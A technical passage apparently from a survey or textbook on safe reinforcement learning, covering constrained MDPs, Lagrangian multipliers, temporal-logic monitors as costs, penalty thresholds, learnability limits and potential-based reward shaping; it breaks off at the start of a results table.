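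### Which reading suits which rule

An agent should be required to have zero violations when even one would be unacceptable and the agent is able to avoid them all. For example, a program can always refrain from sending a message. But a robot whose only route to the dock runs beside water cannot rule out a slip, so a zero-violation requirement would forbid it from ever setting out. Wachi and colleagues note that even when the requirement is achievable, meeting it usually reduces the agent's reward.

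A probability limit suits rules where the first violation does most of the damage, such as a crash or a leaked file, and where outcomes are partly random. The limit $\varepsilon$ means little without the period it covers. An independent risk of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps. A limit of 0.01 per run allows about ten violating runs a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day.

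A cost budget fits harm that accumulates and that people would trade off against other goals, such as wear on a robot's joint or time spent slightly above a speed limit. Researchers also use it for crashes, largely because it is the easiest of the three to train with.

### Constrained MDPs and the Lagrangian method

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function $c$ and a budget $d$ added. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The task is to

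$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary learning problem by giving cost a price, the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this is the same as maximising the reward $r - \lambda c$, which any reinforcement-learning algorithm can do. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current price and adjusting the price to the measured average cost $\hat J_C$:

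$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

With a budget of 25 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by 0.2, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations. A fixed penalty is the special case in which someone sets $\lambda$ in advance and never updates it.

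The multiplier $\lambda$ lags behind the policy because it adds up all past excesses of cost over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The policy then keeps growing more cautious, beyond what is needed, $\lambda$ slowly falls, and the violations return. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to these oscillations. To reduce them, they added two terms to the multiplier, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing.

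### Turning a monitor's violations into costs

A constrained MDP needs a cost at every step, and a monitor can supply it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine monitors with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. In their method, PPO-LTL, each rule has its own automaton, and a transition that signals a violation produces a cost, with a larger weight for more serious rules. In a driving simulator, the learner also receives the automaton's state as part of its input. The method then judges each action by its estimated advantage in reward minus its estimated disadvantage in cost,

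$$\hat A = \hat A_r - \sum_k \lambda_k \hat A_c^{(k)},$$

and adjusts the multipliers as above. The automata can also track liveness requirements, for which the cost continues until the agent reaches the goal.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested PPO-LTL on a simulated robot moving among coloured zones, with rules such as "avoid blue until green", and on CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained each method three times.

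| Method | Zones: reward | Zones: wall hits | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 |
| PPO with a shield | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 |
| PPO-LTL, stricter budget | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, looser budget | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 |

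In the zones, PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward, but it had no memory of the temporal rules and had a violation cost of 57. PPO-LTL hit walls at least as often as plain PPO. In CARLA, the stricter version's collision rate was 45% below plain PPO's, though the difference is about as large as the spread between training runs. Other figures are hard to reconcile with the headline result. The stricter version's reported average cost was 0.25 against a limit of 0.02, so if both are on the same scale, it finished well above the limit. Its listed number of collisions was 154, against 8 for plain PPO, which doesn't seem to match the collision rates. A variant with only a "no collisions" rule and no temporal rules had a collision rate of 0.193 and completed 27% of the route.

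The monitors added 4% to training time in the zones and less than 1% in CARLA. This low overhead makes the design attractive even if the evidence that it reduces collisions is weak. The accompanying theorem shows that training settles, on average, near a point where small changes to the policy and the penalty weight no longer help. The remaining error does not shrink to zero however long training runs, and the theorem does not bound violations.

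### Rare disasters and dense feedback

A budget on average cost allows many safe runs to offset a catastrophic one. *BCPPO* (2026) shows that a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of $L$ in the rest stays within a budget $d$ whenever $0.05L \le d$. With a budget of 25, each bad run can have a cost of 500. The multiplier cannot correct this because it depends only on the average.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, then averaged the cost of the worst 10% of episodes. This average, the conditional value at risk, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they are poor evidence that a policy can meet an average budget and still have very high costs in some episodes. The clearest example comes from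 CPO, an algorithm that restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within its limit. On one task, its average cost was 19, within budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

One remedy is to apply the budget to every run instead of to the average. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, much as a monitor adds a counter, and the agent loses reward once the budget is gone. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, an ordinary Lagrangian method had an average cost of 16.7 during training, and a tenth of its episodes cost 51 or more. Sauté's average was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes cost nothing, but its task score was slightly lower (2.81 against 2.91). Some episodes still had high costs, since an average of 0.22 means that the remaining episodes must have cost at least 22 each on average.

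Tetteh and Fleming tried this remedy and three other kinds of stricter constraint on navigation among many hazards. With all four, tightening the constraint drove the reward towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes still exceeded five times the budget. On simulated running and walking tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget and still earned high reward. The outcome seems to depend on whether safe, high-reward episodes are common enough for the agent to learn from, although other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain it.

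The main argument for costs is that they are easy to learn from. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that monitors give dense feedback, with a separate signal for each rule during the run, and that blocking actions can restrict exploration. Unlike a classical shield, costs also need no model of the environment. The paper's comparison with a shield adds little to this argument. The shielded robot hit walls in 12% of cases, which an accurate shield with a rule against hitting walls would have prevented, so the result probably reflects the particular shield used.

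Mestres and colleagues provide better support for the argument about feedback. They considered assigning one cost to a whole run according to whether it stayed safe, which matches a probability limit exactly. They found that this tended to stall learning, and they suspect the signal was too sparse. Instead, they assign a cost at every step, which also falls as the robot moves away from the unsafe region. Without discounting, a suitable limit on this cost still implies the probability limit. An agent can therefore have both dense feedback and a limit on rare disasters, but the constraint is stricter than the probability limit requires.

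### Safe during training or only afterwards

Every requirement so far concerns a single policy, but an agent goes through thousands of policies during learning before it reaches the last one. Only the final policy has to be safe if training happens in a simulator, whereas a real robot that learns by acting can do damage with its early policies. Wachi and colleagues therefore classify algorithms by whether their safety guarantee holds during training, after convergence or both. They list no guarantee for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two of the most widely used algorithms. Algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded data are safe during training because they do not act.

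Lagrangian training is a poor choice where early violations matter, because the penalty increases only after the cost exceeds its limit. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that PPO-Lagrangian was over its limit for 68% and 81% of training on two simulated driving tasks. Their update, which estimates disturbances to the cost and tightens the limit gradually, reduced this to 42% and 47%. This is a clear improvement, but the agent is still not safe during training.

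Other methods restrict each update so that the next policy stays within the constraint. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, every policy executed over $T$ updates satisfies the constraints with probability at least $1 - T\delta$. For an overall failure probability of 1% over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ has to be 0.00001. Mestres and colleagues estimate which updates will respect the constraint, then choose the one closest to the update that would most improve reward. They prove that if the initial policy is safe, any later violation of the constraint will be small with high probability. When the constraint is a cost budget, however, this guarantee covers only the average cost, so a single run during training can still go badly wrong.

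Such theorems also require a lot of data. Under the formula of Mestres and colleagues, estimating a violation probability to within 0.01, with a 1% probability of failure, takes about 120,000 episodes per update. Estimating the gradient of that probability for a large network takes far more. Their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone did not meet this requirement, although the trained policies violated their constraints much less often than policies trained with plain PPO.

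Most of this difficulty disappears when the transition probabilities are known. Goodall and Belardinelli's method can then keep the violation probability below $\varepsilon$ from the first episode by replacing actions that are too risky. If the agent has to learn those probabilities, the guarantee starts only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, including the dangerous ones.

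## Putting the property into the reward as a penalty

The simplest way to train an agent to respect a rule is to subtract a penalty $K$ from its reward when the monitor first enters its violating state:

$$r'_t = r_t - K \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the monitor first reports a violation at step } t].$$

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on this reward, provided that the agent's input includes the monitor's state. The difficulty is choosing $K$.

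### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 or a safe route that earns 6, and the shortcut breaks the rule with probability $p$. The shortcut is then worth $10 - pK$ on average, so the robot prefers the safe route only if

$$10 - pK < 6, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K > \frac{4}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.01$ the penalty must exceed 400. Suppose the violation comes 200 steps after the choice of route, the discount factor is 0.99, and 10 and 6 are already discounted totals. Discounting then reduces only the penalty, to $0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$ of its nominal size, so the penalty must exceed about 2,985. The table gives the threshold for other cases, to three significant figures.

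| Probability of violation | Violation at once | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 299 | 6,090 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 2,990 | 60,900 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 29,900 | 609,000 |

No penalty fixed in advance works for every environment, because for any penalty $K$, the robot will take a shortcut like this one if the probability of violation is below $4/K$.

Discounting also distorts the choice between two risks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 7% chance of a violation 200 steps from now counts for slightly less than a 1% chance of an immediate one. An agent that can't avoid all risk may therefore postpone a violation even when waiting makes it more likely.

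With $K = 400$, the robot will accept an extra 1% risk for any gain above 4. This makes a penalty a poor way to express a limit on the probability of violation. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and $p = 0.01$. The best policy takes the shortcut half the time, which earns 8 on average and reaches the limit exactly. But the robot always takes the shortcut if $K$ is below 400 and never takes it if $K$ is above 400. At exactly 400, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the penalised reward doesn't favour the right one. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty towards 400 automatically but doesn't break this tie.

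An enormous penalty causes other problems. Until the robot has experienced a violation, the size of the penalty has no effect on what it learns. After 100 trips along the shortcut, there is a 37% chance that it has had no violation. If so, the shortcut looks better than the safe route. And if every useful action carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes doing nothing the best policy.

### Bounds from knowledge of the environment

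A bound on the total reward is enough for a partial guarantee. Suppose that there is no discounting and that the expected total rewards of any two policies differ by at most $B$. Let $v(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ breaks the rule, $\pi_K$ the best policy under penalty $K$, and $\pi_s$ the safest policy. Since $\pi_K$ does at least as well as $\pi_s$ on the penalised reward,

$$J_R(\pi_K) - K\,v(\pi_K) \;\ge\; J_R(\pi_s) - K\,v(\pi_s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(\pi_K) - v(\pi_s) \;\le\; \frac{B}{K}.$$

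For runs of at most 400 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, $B$ is 400. A penalty of 40,000 keeps the probability of violation within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, whatever the transition probabilities are. This guarantee holds only if training finds the best policy.

Reaching the lowest probability exactly requires more knowledge. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for tasks in which every violation ends the run. There is no discounting, and a policy that might never finish has an unboundedly low value, so waiting forever is not an option. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, from every starting state. Their bound uses two quantities:

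- The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
- The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference in their probabilities of ending safely, over all starting states. $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

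If ordinary rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, and the reward for entering any unsafe state is below

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\},$$

then every optimal policy is safe. The proof compares an optimal policy with a safest one. Leaving the penalty aside, the less safe policy can earn at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ more, while its extra risk is at least $C$ from some state. Below $\bar R$, the extra risk therefore costs more than the policy can gain. This step also needs the reward range to include zero.

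Suppose our robot chooses a route once, its rewards lie between 0 and 10, and $p = 0.01$. Then $D = 1$ and $C = 0.01$, so the formula gives $-1{,}000$. In *ROSARL* this number replaces the usual reward for a run that ends in a violation. With a replacement reward of $x$, the shortcut has an expected reward of $0.99 \times 10 + 0.01x$, so any $x$ below $-390$ makes the safe route better. The formula gives a lower number because it has to work for every reward function in the range. If the safe route earned nothing, for example, $x$ would have to be below $-990$.

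Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any reward above $\bar R$ makes the optimal policy unsafe. This is too strong because $-500$ works in the example, and no penalty would be needed if the safe route already gave more reward. Also, $C$ is zero whenever two policies are equally safe, which leaves the bound undefined. The proof still works if $C$ is instead defined as the smallest gap between a safest policy and a less safe one.

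Calculating $C$ and $D$ requires knowing how every policy behaves. The practical algorithm instead sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, which amounts to assuming $C = 1$. This suits a deterministic environment, but the theorem doesn't cover this penalty in a random one, such as a slippery floor. There, the algorithm relies on accidents to lower the value estimates and raise the penalty.

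Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties of up to 5 in a lava grid world where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They also tested it on a simulated robot navigating among hazards, where a collision ended the run with a reward of $-1$. Plain TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero all learned fast, risky routes. Adding the learned penalty to TRPO greatly reduced collisions but also lowered the return. The comparison with plain TRPO mostly shows that a penalty of 1 was too small.

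### What a reward can express without knowing the environment

The designer usually has to choose the reward without knowing the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines when such a reward can replace a safety property. It leaves out the task reward and requires only that every policy that maximizes the expected value of this reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the property.

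A discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities cannot, in general, guarantee that an optimal policy maximizes the probability of satisfying the property. For some fixed set of states, actions and labels, whatever the reward function and discount factor below 1, some transition probabilities make a reward-optimal policy less likely to satisfy the property than another policy. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. Alur and colleagues prove it for properties of the form "eventually reach $b$" and note that the proof adapts easily to safety. The agent that prefers a 7% risk later to a 1% risk now illustrates the problem for a simple penalty.

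Using the long-run average reward avoids this problem. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step until the monitor reports a violation and 0 per step from then on. A run's average is then 1 if it never violates the property and 0 if it does, however late the violation comes. In any finite MDP, the expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the property. But Alur and colleagues point out that learning algorithms for average reward are known to converge only under extra assumptions about the environment.

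Safety is hard to learn partly because a tiny change in the environment can reverse the right choice. Suppose a robot must stay out of the water while waiting forever in one of two cells. In the first cell, it slips into the water with probability 0.000001 per step, so it will eventually break the rule with probability 1. In the second, it never slips. Swapping the two cells changes no transition probability by more than a millionth, but it reverses which cell the robot should choose.

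Discounted rewards are much less sensitive, since a small enough change in the transition probabilities changes every policy's value only slightly. Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove another impossibility result, for methods that turn safety into discounted reward and may also alter the MDP. If such a method works without knowing the transition probabilities and takes at most one step in the real environment for each step in the altered one, it cannot guarantee that a policy close enough to optimal for the reward is also close to optimal for safety. The proof extends to any bounded number of real steps per altered step, but they left the unbounded case open.

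### What an agent can learn from samples

The waiting robot also shows why experience may not be enough. If it slips with probability $p$ per step in one of the cells, it may well try both many times and stay dry, which leaves it no basis for choosing between them.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) turn this into a general theorem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They call an LTL formula learnable if some algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for it in every finite MDP, with every labelling. For any $\epsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must output, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples must be polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, so it may not depend on the transition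 probabilities.

A formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any trace settle whether the trace satisfies it. The negative half holds even if the algorithm can sample transitions from any state it likes and has unlimited computing time. For every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments much like the two versions of the waiting problem. To succeed in both, an algorithm needs at least

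$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta = 0.1$ that is about 1,600 samples when $p$ is 0.001 and 1.6 million when $p$ is a millionth. Since $p$ is unknown, the agent never knows when it has enough. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples they needed for a 90% chance of success rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Alur and colleagues proved independently that no algorithm can learn all safety properties with this kind of guarantee.

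The requirement "not on a bomb in the first 400 steps" is finitary, but "never on a bomb" is not. Seaquest's 30-step surfacing rule is not finitary either, despite its deadline, because it applies forever. If every run has a fixed maximum length, all of these requirements become finitary and therefore learnable. A known lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities also restores a guarantee, because it rules out arbitrarily rare slips.

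Yang, Littman and Carbin's later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), explains why rewards are easier to learn. It proves that an objective is learnable if any two traces with a long enough common beginning have nearly the same score. Its definition of learnable doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial, but that number still may not depend on the transition probabilities. Discounted reward meets the condition on traces because distant rewards hardly count. Safety doesn't, because two traces can agree for a million safe steps before one of them breaks the rule, and their scores are then 1 and 0. A discounted penalty therefore gives the agent an objective it can provably learn, but one that puts little weight on late violations.

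### Eventual discounting

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) changes when discounting applies. The method covers all of LTL, including requirements to do something infinitely often. A run satisfies such a requirement if it visits the accepting states of the requirement's automaton infinitely often. The agent receives a reward of 1 on each visit.

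Ordinary discounting can make such an agent choose an action that is less likely to satisfy the property. Suppose action A is certain to lead to an accepting visit every second step, while action B has a 60% chance of leading to a visit every step and a 40% chance of leading to none at all. With a discount factor of 0.99, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 60, so the agent chooses B despite its 40% chance of failure. Eventual discounting applies the factor $\gamma$ only at accepting states, so the time between visits doesn't matter. A is then worth 100 and B is still worth 60, so the agent chooses A.

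Let $\pi_\gamma$ be the best policy under eventual discounting. Voloshin and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi) - \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_\gamma}(\varphi) \;\le\; 2m\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the largest expected number of accepting visits in runs that fail, over all policies. For finite sets of states and actions, $m$ is finite, so the gap vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With infinitely many policies to choose from, $m$ can be infinite and the bound is then empty.

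For a safety property, this version brings back the original problem. Every monitor state except the violating one is accepting, so the usual discounting applies at every safe step. If violating runs last 200 steps on average before the violation and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is about 4, which is useless because a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1.

Goodall and Belardinelli reverse the scheme. They charge a cost of 1 at every step in a violating state and discount only there. Since the monitor never leaves that state, every violating run costs $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, whether the violation comes at step 2 or step 2,000. Safe runs cost nothing, so

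$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{violation}).$$

In a finite product process, minimising this cost is the same as minimising the probability of violation, for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for discounted rewards, because that result assumes discounting at every step. The results on learning from samples still apply.

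For the robot choosing between routes, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 4 per step after a violation adds up to 400, which is the threshold for $p = 0.01$. The threshold no longer grows with the delay, but it still grows as $p$ shrinks. Because the task reward and the penalty now follow different discounting rules, the agent needs a separate value estimate for each. Goodall and Belardinelli use the penalty only to train the backup policy that supplies their replacement actions.

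*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) instead adds the eventually discounted reward for satisfying the formula to the task reward, with a weight $\lambda$. It shows that, under certain assumptions, there is an exact weight that makes the agent put satisfying the formula first. Finding this weight in practice can be difficult. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with a group of others that included a Q-learning agent with a manually chosen weight of this kind. As a group, the other methods were less consistently safe than theirs.

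### Rewards that depend on the monitor's state

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs a reward on each transition. It has a set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a transition function $\delta_u$ that maps the current state and label set to the next state, and a function $\delta_r$ that gives the reward for each transition. The monitor for the bomb rule becomes a reward machine if the transition from $q_2$ to $q_3$ gives a reward of $-K$ and every other transition gives 0. Reward machines can also describe the task itself. In an example from Yang and colleagues' later paper, a robot in a grid with fire receives a reward of 1 when it is in a cell labelled "goal" but not "fire".

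Running the reward machine alongside the MDP gives a product MDP with an ordinary reward function and exactly preserves each policy's return, so standard algorithms apply. Yang and colleagues prove that the discounted return of a reward machine is learnable. Neither result bounds the probability of violation, because choosing the penalty $K$ is as hard as before.

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a related design, the restraining bolt, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt is separate from the agent and has its own sensors, which may detect things that the agent's do not. It tracks temporal-logic formulas over finite traces and gives the agent extra reward for satisfying them. The agent also receives the states of the formulas' automata as input, so it can learn the rule without knowing what the labels mean. The bolt doesn't block any actions, so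 if breaking the rule earns enough task reward, the best policy is still to break it.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build reward monitors that score how well a run is doing on a scale from 0 to 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "always" the lowest value so far, and "eventually" the highest. If a label measures the robot's distance from water, "always" therefore keeps the value from its closest approach. For safety formulas, the monitor gives a fixed reward $\zeta \le 0$ at every remaining step after a violation. This is meant to prevent an agent that runs a red light from recovering to a positive return by driving well afterwards.

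If $\zeta$ is zero, the only punishment is the loss of future reward. Suppose the shortcut gives its reward of 10 on arrival and any violation happens before that. With $p = 0.01$, the shortcut's expected reward is still 9.9, and the robot prefers the safe route only if $p$ exceeds 0.4. A violation on the last step is not punished, because no future reward is left to lose. A negative $\zeta$ works like a penalty that grows with the time remaining. With $p = 0.01$, 200 steps left and no discounting, $\zeta$ would have to be below $-1.95$ to make the safe route better. All other rewards also have to stop after a violation, or the agent can keep collecting them.

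Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor correctly computes the formula's value at every step of a finite trace. This guarantee covers the reward signal, not the agent's safety. In their experiments, agents trained with graded monitors did at least as well on task completion as those trained with true-or-false monitors. In some environments they completed more of the task and learned faster, probably because a true-or-false monitor often gives no reward until the agent has satisfied the whole formula.

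## Shaping the reward with a safety property

A penalty changes which policy is best, whereas reward shaping is meant to help the agent find the best policy sooner by giving it extra reward along the way. Badly chosen extra reward can still change which policy is best. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

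### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away again, so riding in circles gains nothing.

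To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra reward over the first $T$ steps of a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) \;=\; \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run goes on. An endless run therefore collects exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$ in extra reward, whatever the agent does. Averaging over runs gives, for every policy $\pi$,

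$$V'_\pi(s_0) = V_\pi(s_0) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $V_\pi$ is the policy's expected return under the original reward and $V'_\pi$ its expected return after shaping.

Shaping changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so it preserves the full ranking of policies, including which is optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

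### A violating policy stays best

The same proof shows why shaping cannot enforce a rule. Take the earlier undiscounted choice between a shortcut worth 10 and a safe route worth 6. Suppose the shortcut crosses a bomb cell and always breaks the rule, while the safe route crosses a plain cell. The designer gives the start and the plain cell a potential of 5, the bomb cell a potential of −100, and the end of the run a potential of 0.

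| | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 6 |
| Extra reward on the first step | −105 | 0 |
| Extra reward on the last step | +100 | −5 |
| Total | 5 | 1 |

The robot loses 105 when it steps onto the bomb but gets 100 back when it leaves. The shortcut is still better by 4, as it would be under any other potential.

Assigning the low potential to the monitor's violating state, which the monitor never leaves, does not help either. With a potential of −100 there and a discount factor of 0.99, every step after the violation adds a shaping reward of $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels the penalty at the moment of violation.

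Shaping does change the order in which the agent tries things. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial value estimates from the potential. A potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good. It can keep a robot away from bombs early in training, but a robot that keeps exploring will eventually learn that the shortcut earns more reward.

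The ideal potential is the value of the best policy. The agent is still trying to learn that value, but a rough estimate can be easy to write down, and a good one can save a lot of exploration. Klassen describes a grid world from the original experiments in which each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is roughly the expected number of steps needed to reach it, and the potential is the negative of that number.

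### Where a run ends

If a run stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish. The agent's actions affect which state is last, so this term can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the state that earns nothing whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99.

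The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where a run stops, even if it stops because time is up. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

This condition matters for safety rules because many training set-ups end the run at the first violation. Suppose the robot earns its 10 on reaching the bomb cell and the run ends there, with the potential still at −100. The shortcut's total is then $10 - 105 = -95$, so the robot takes the safe route. It does so because the remaining potential acts as an added penalty of 100. A designer who believes the reward is only shaped has no reason to check whether that penalty is large enough.

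*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) specifies a task with temporal-logic formulas joined by nodes such as "one after the other" and "at least two of these". Each run gets a score that is positive if it satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it, and the size of the score is the margin. The paper uses the score of the run so far as a potential and deliberately does not set it to zero at the end. The shaping rewards therefore add up to the run's discounted final score, minus an amount fixed by the start state, so they train the agent on the specification itself. A second potential, which rewards progress on each of several parallel subtasks, is set to zero at the end and only guides the agent.

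In this design, once a run has broken a safety formula, such as a "never" rule, its score cannot recover, so the potential gives the agent no reason to return to safe behaviour. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a separate penalty for every step in violation, proportional to how serious the violation is. Even with this penalty, they note, the policy with the best expected score need not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. A policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes narrowly fails can outscore one that always narrowly succeeds.

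### From a safety formula to a potential

Writing a good potential by hand requires some knowledge of how much each state is worth. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, compute one from a safety formula instead:

1. Compile the formula into a monitor and form the product with the environment.
2. Find the set $W$ of state-action pairs from which the agent can keep the formula true with certainty. This is the calculation behind a shield. (The paper's main text defines this set incorrectly, and its supplement corrects the mistake.)
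3. Give every pair in $W$ the same potential $C$, and every other pair a lower one:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } (s,a) \in W \\ d(s,a) < C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A natural choice for $d$ is minus the distance to the nearest state in $W$, which encourages an agent that has left $W$ to return. The theory allows any values of $d$ below $C$, so the designer does not need to know the size of the task's rewards. However, a very large gap between $d$ and $C$ would give the agent a strong initial bias, which it might take a long time to unlearn.

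The main example is a robot that cleans up rubbish, which tends to appear near people. The advice is "always keep the human in sight", or $G\,\text{human\_visible}$. Some states where the robot can see the human are still outside $W$, because the human might walk out of view into a side room on the next step.

The formula is an invariant, so the potential depends only on the current state and action. A formula that refers to earlier steps would need a potential that also depends on the monitor's state.

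### Recovering the policy

The robot's task has no end, so Jiang and colleagues maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Shaping suits this setting well because, without discounting, the extra rewards over $n$ steps add up to the last potential minus the first, and this difference divided by $n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Because their potential depends on actions, the extra reward also has to assume a next action:

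$$F(s,a,s') = \Phi(s',a^*) - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in $s'$ for the original task. The agent does not know $a^*$ in advance and uses its current estimate. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, measured relative to the best average reward. Jiang and colleagues prove that the shaped learning problem has the solution

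$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,a).$$

A potential that depends only on the state would lower the value of every action in that state equally, and the agent could simply choose the action with the highest $\hat Q$. Here the shift differs between actions, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \big(\hat Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big).$$

Leaving out this step would be worse than not shaping the reward at all, because the potential is highest for the actions that keep the formula true, and subtracting it makes those actions look worst.

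### Right and wrong advice

Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with shielding, which blocks actions that would break the formula, and with an average-reward learner that received no advice. They tested each piece of advice in one setting where it was right and one where it was wrong.

| Task | Advice | Result with right advice | Result with wrong advice |
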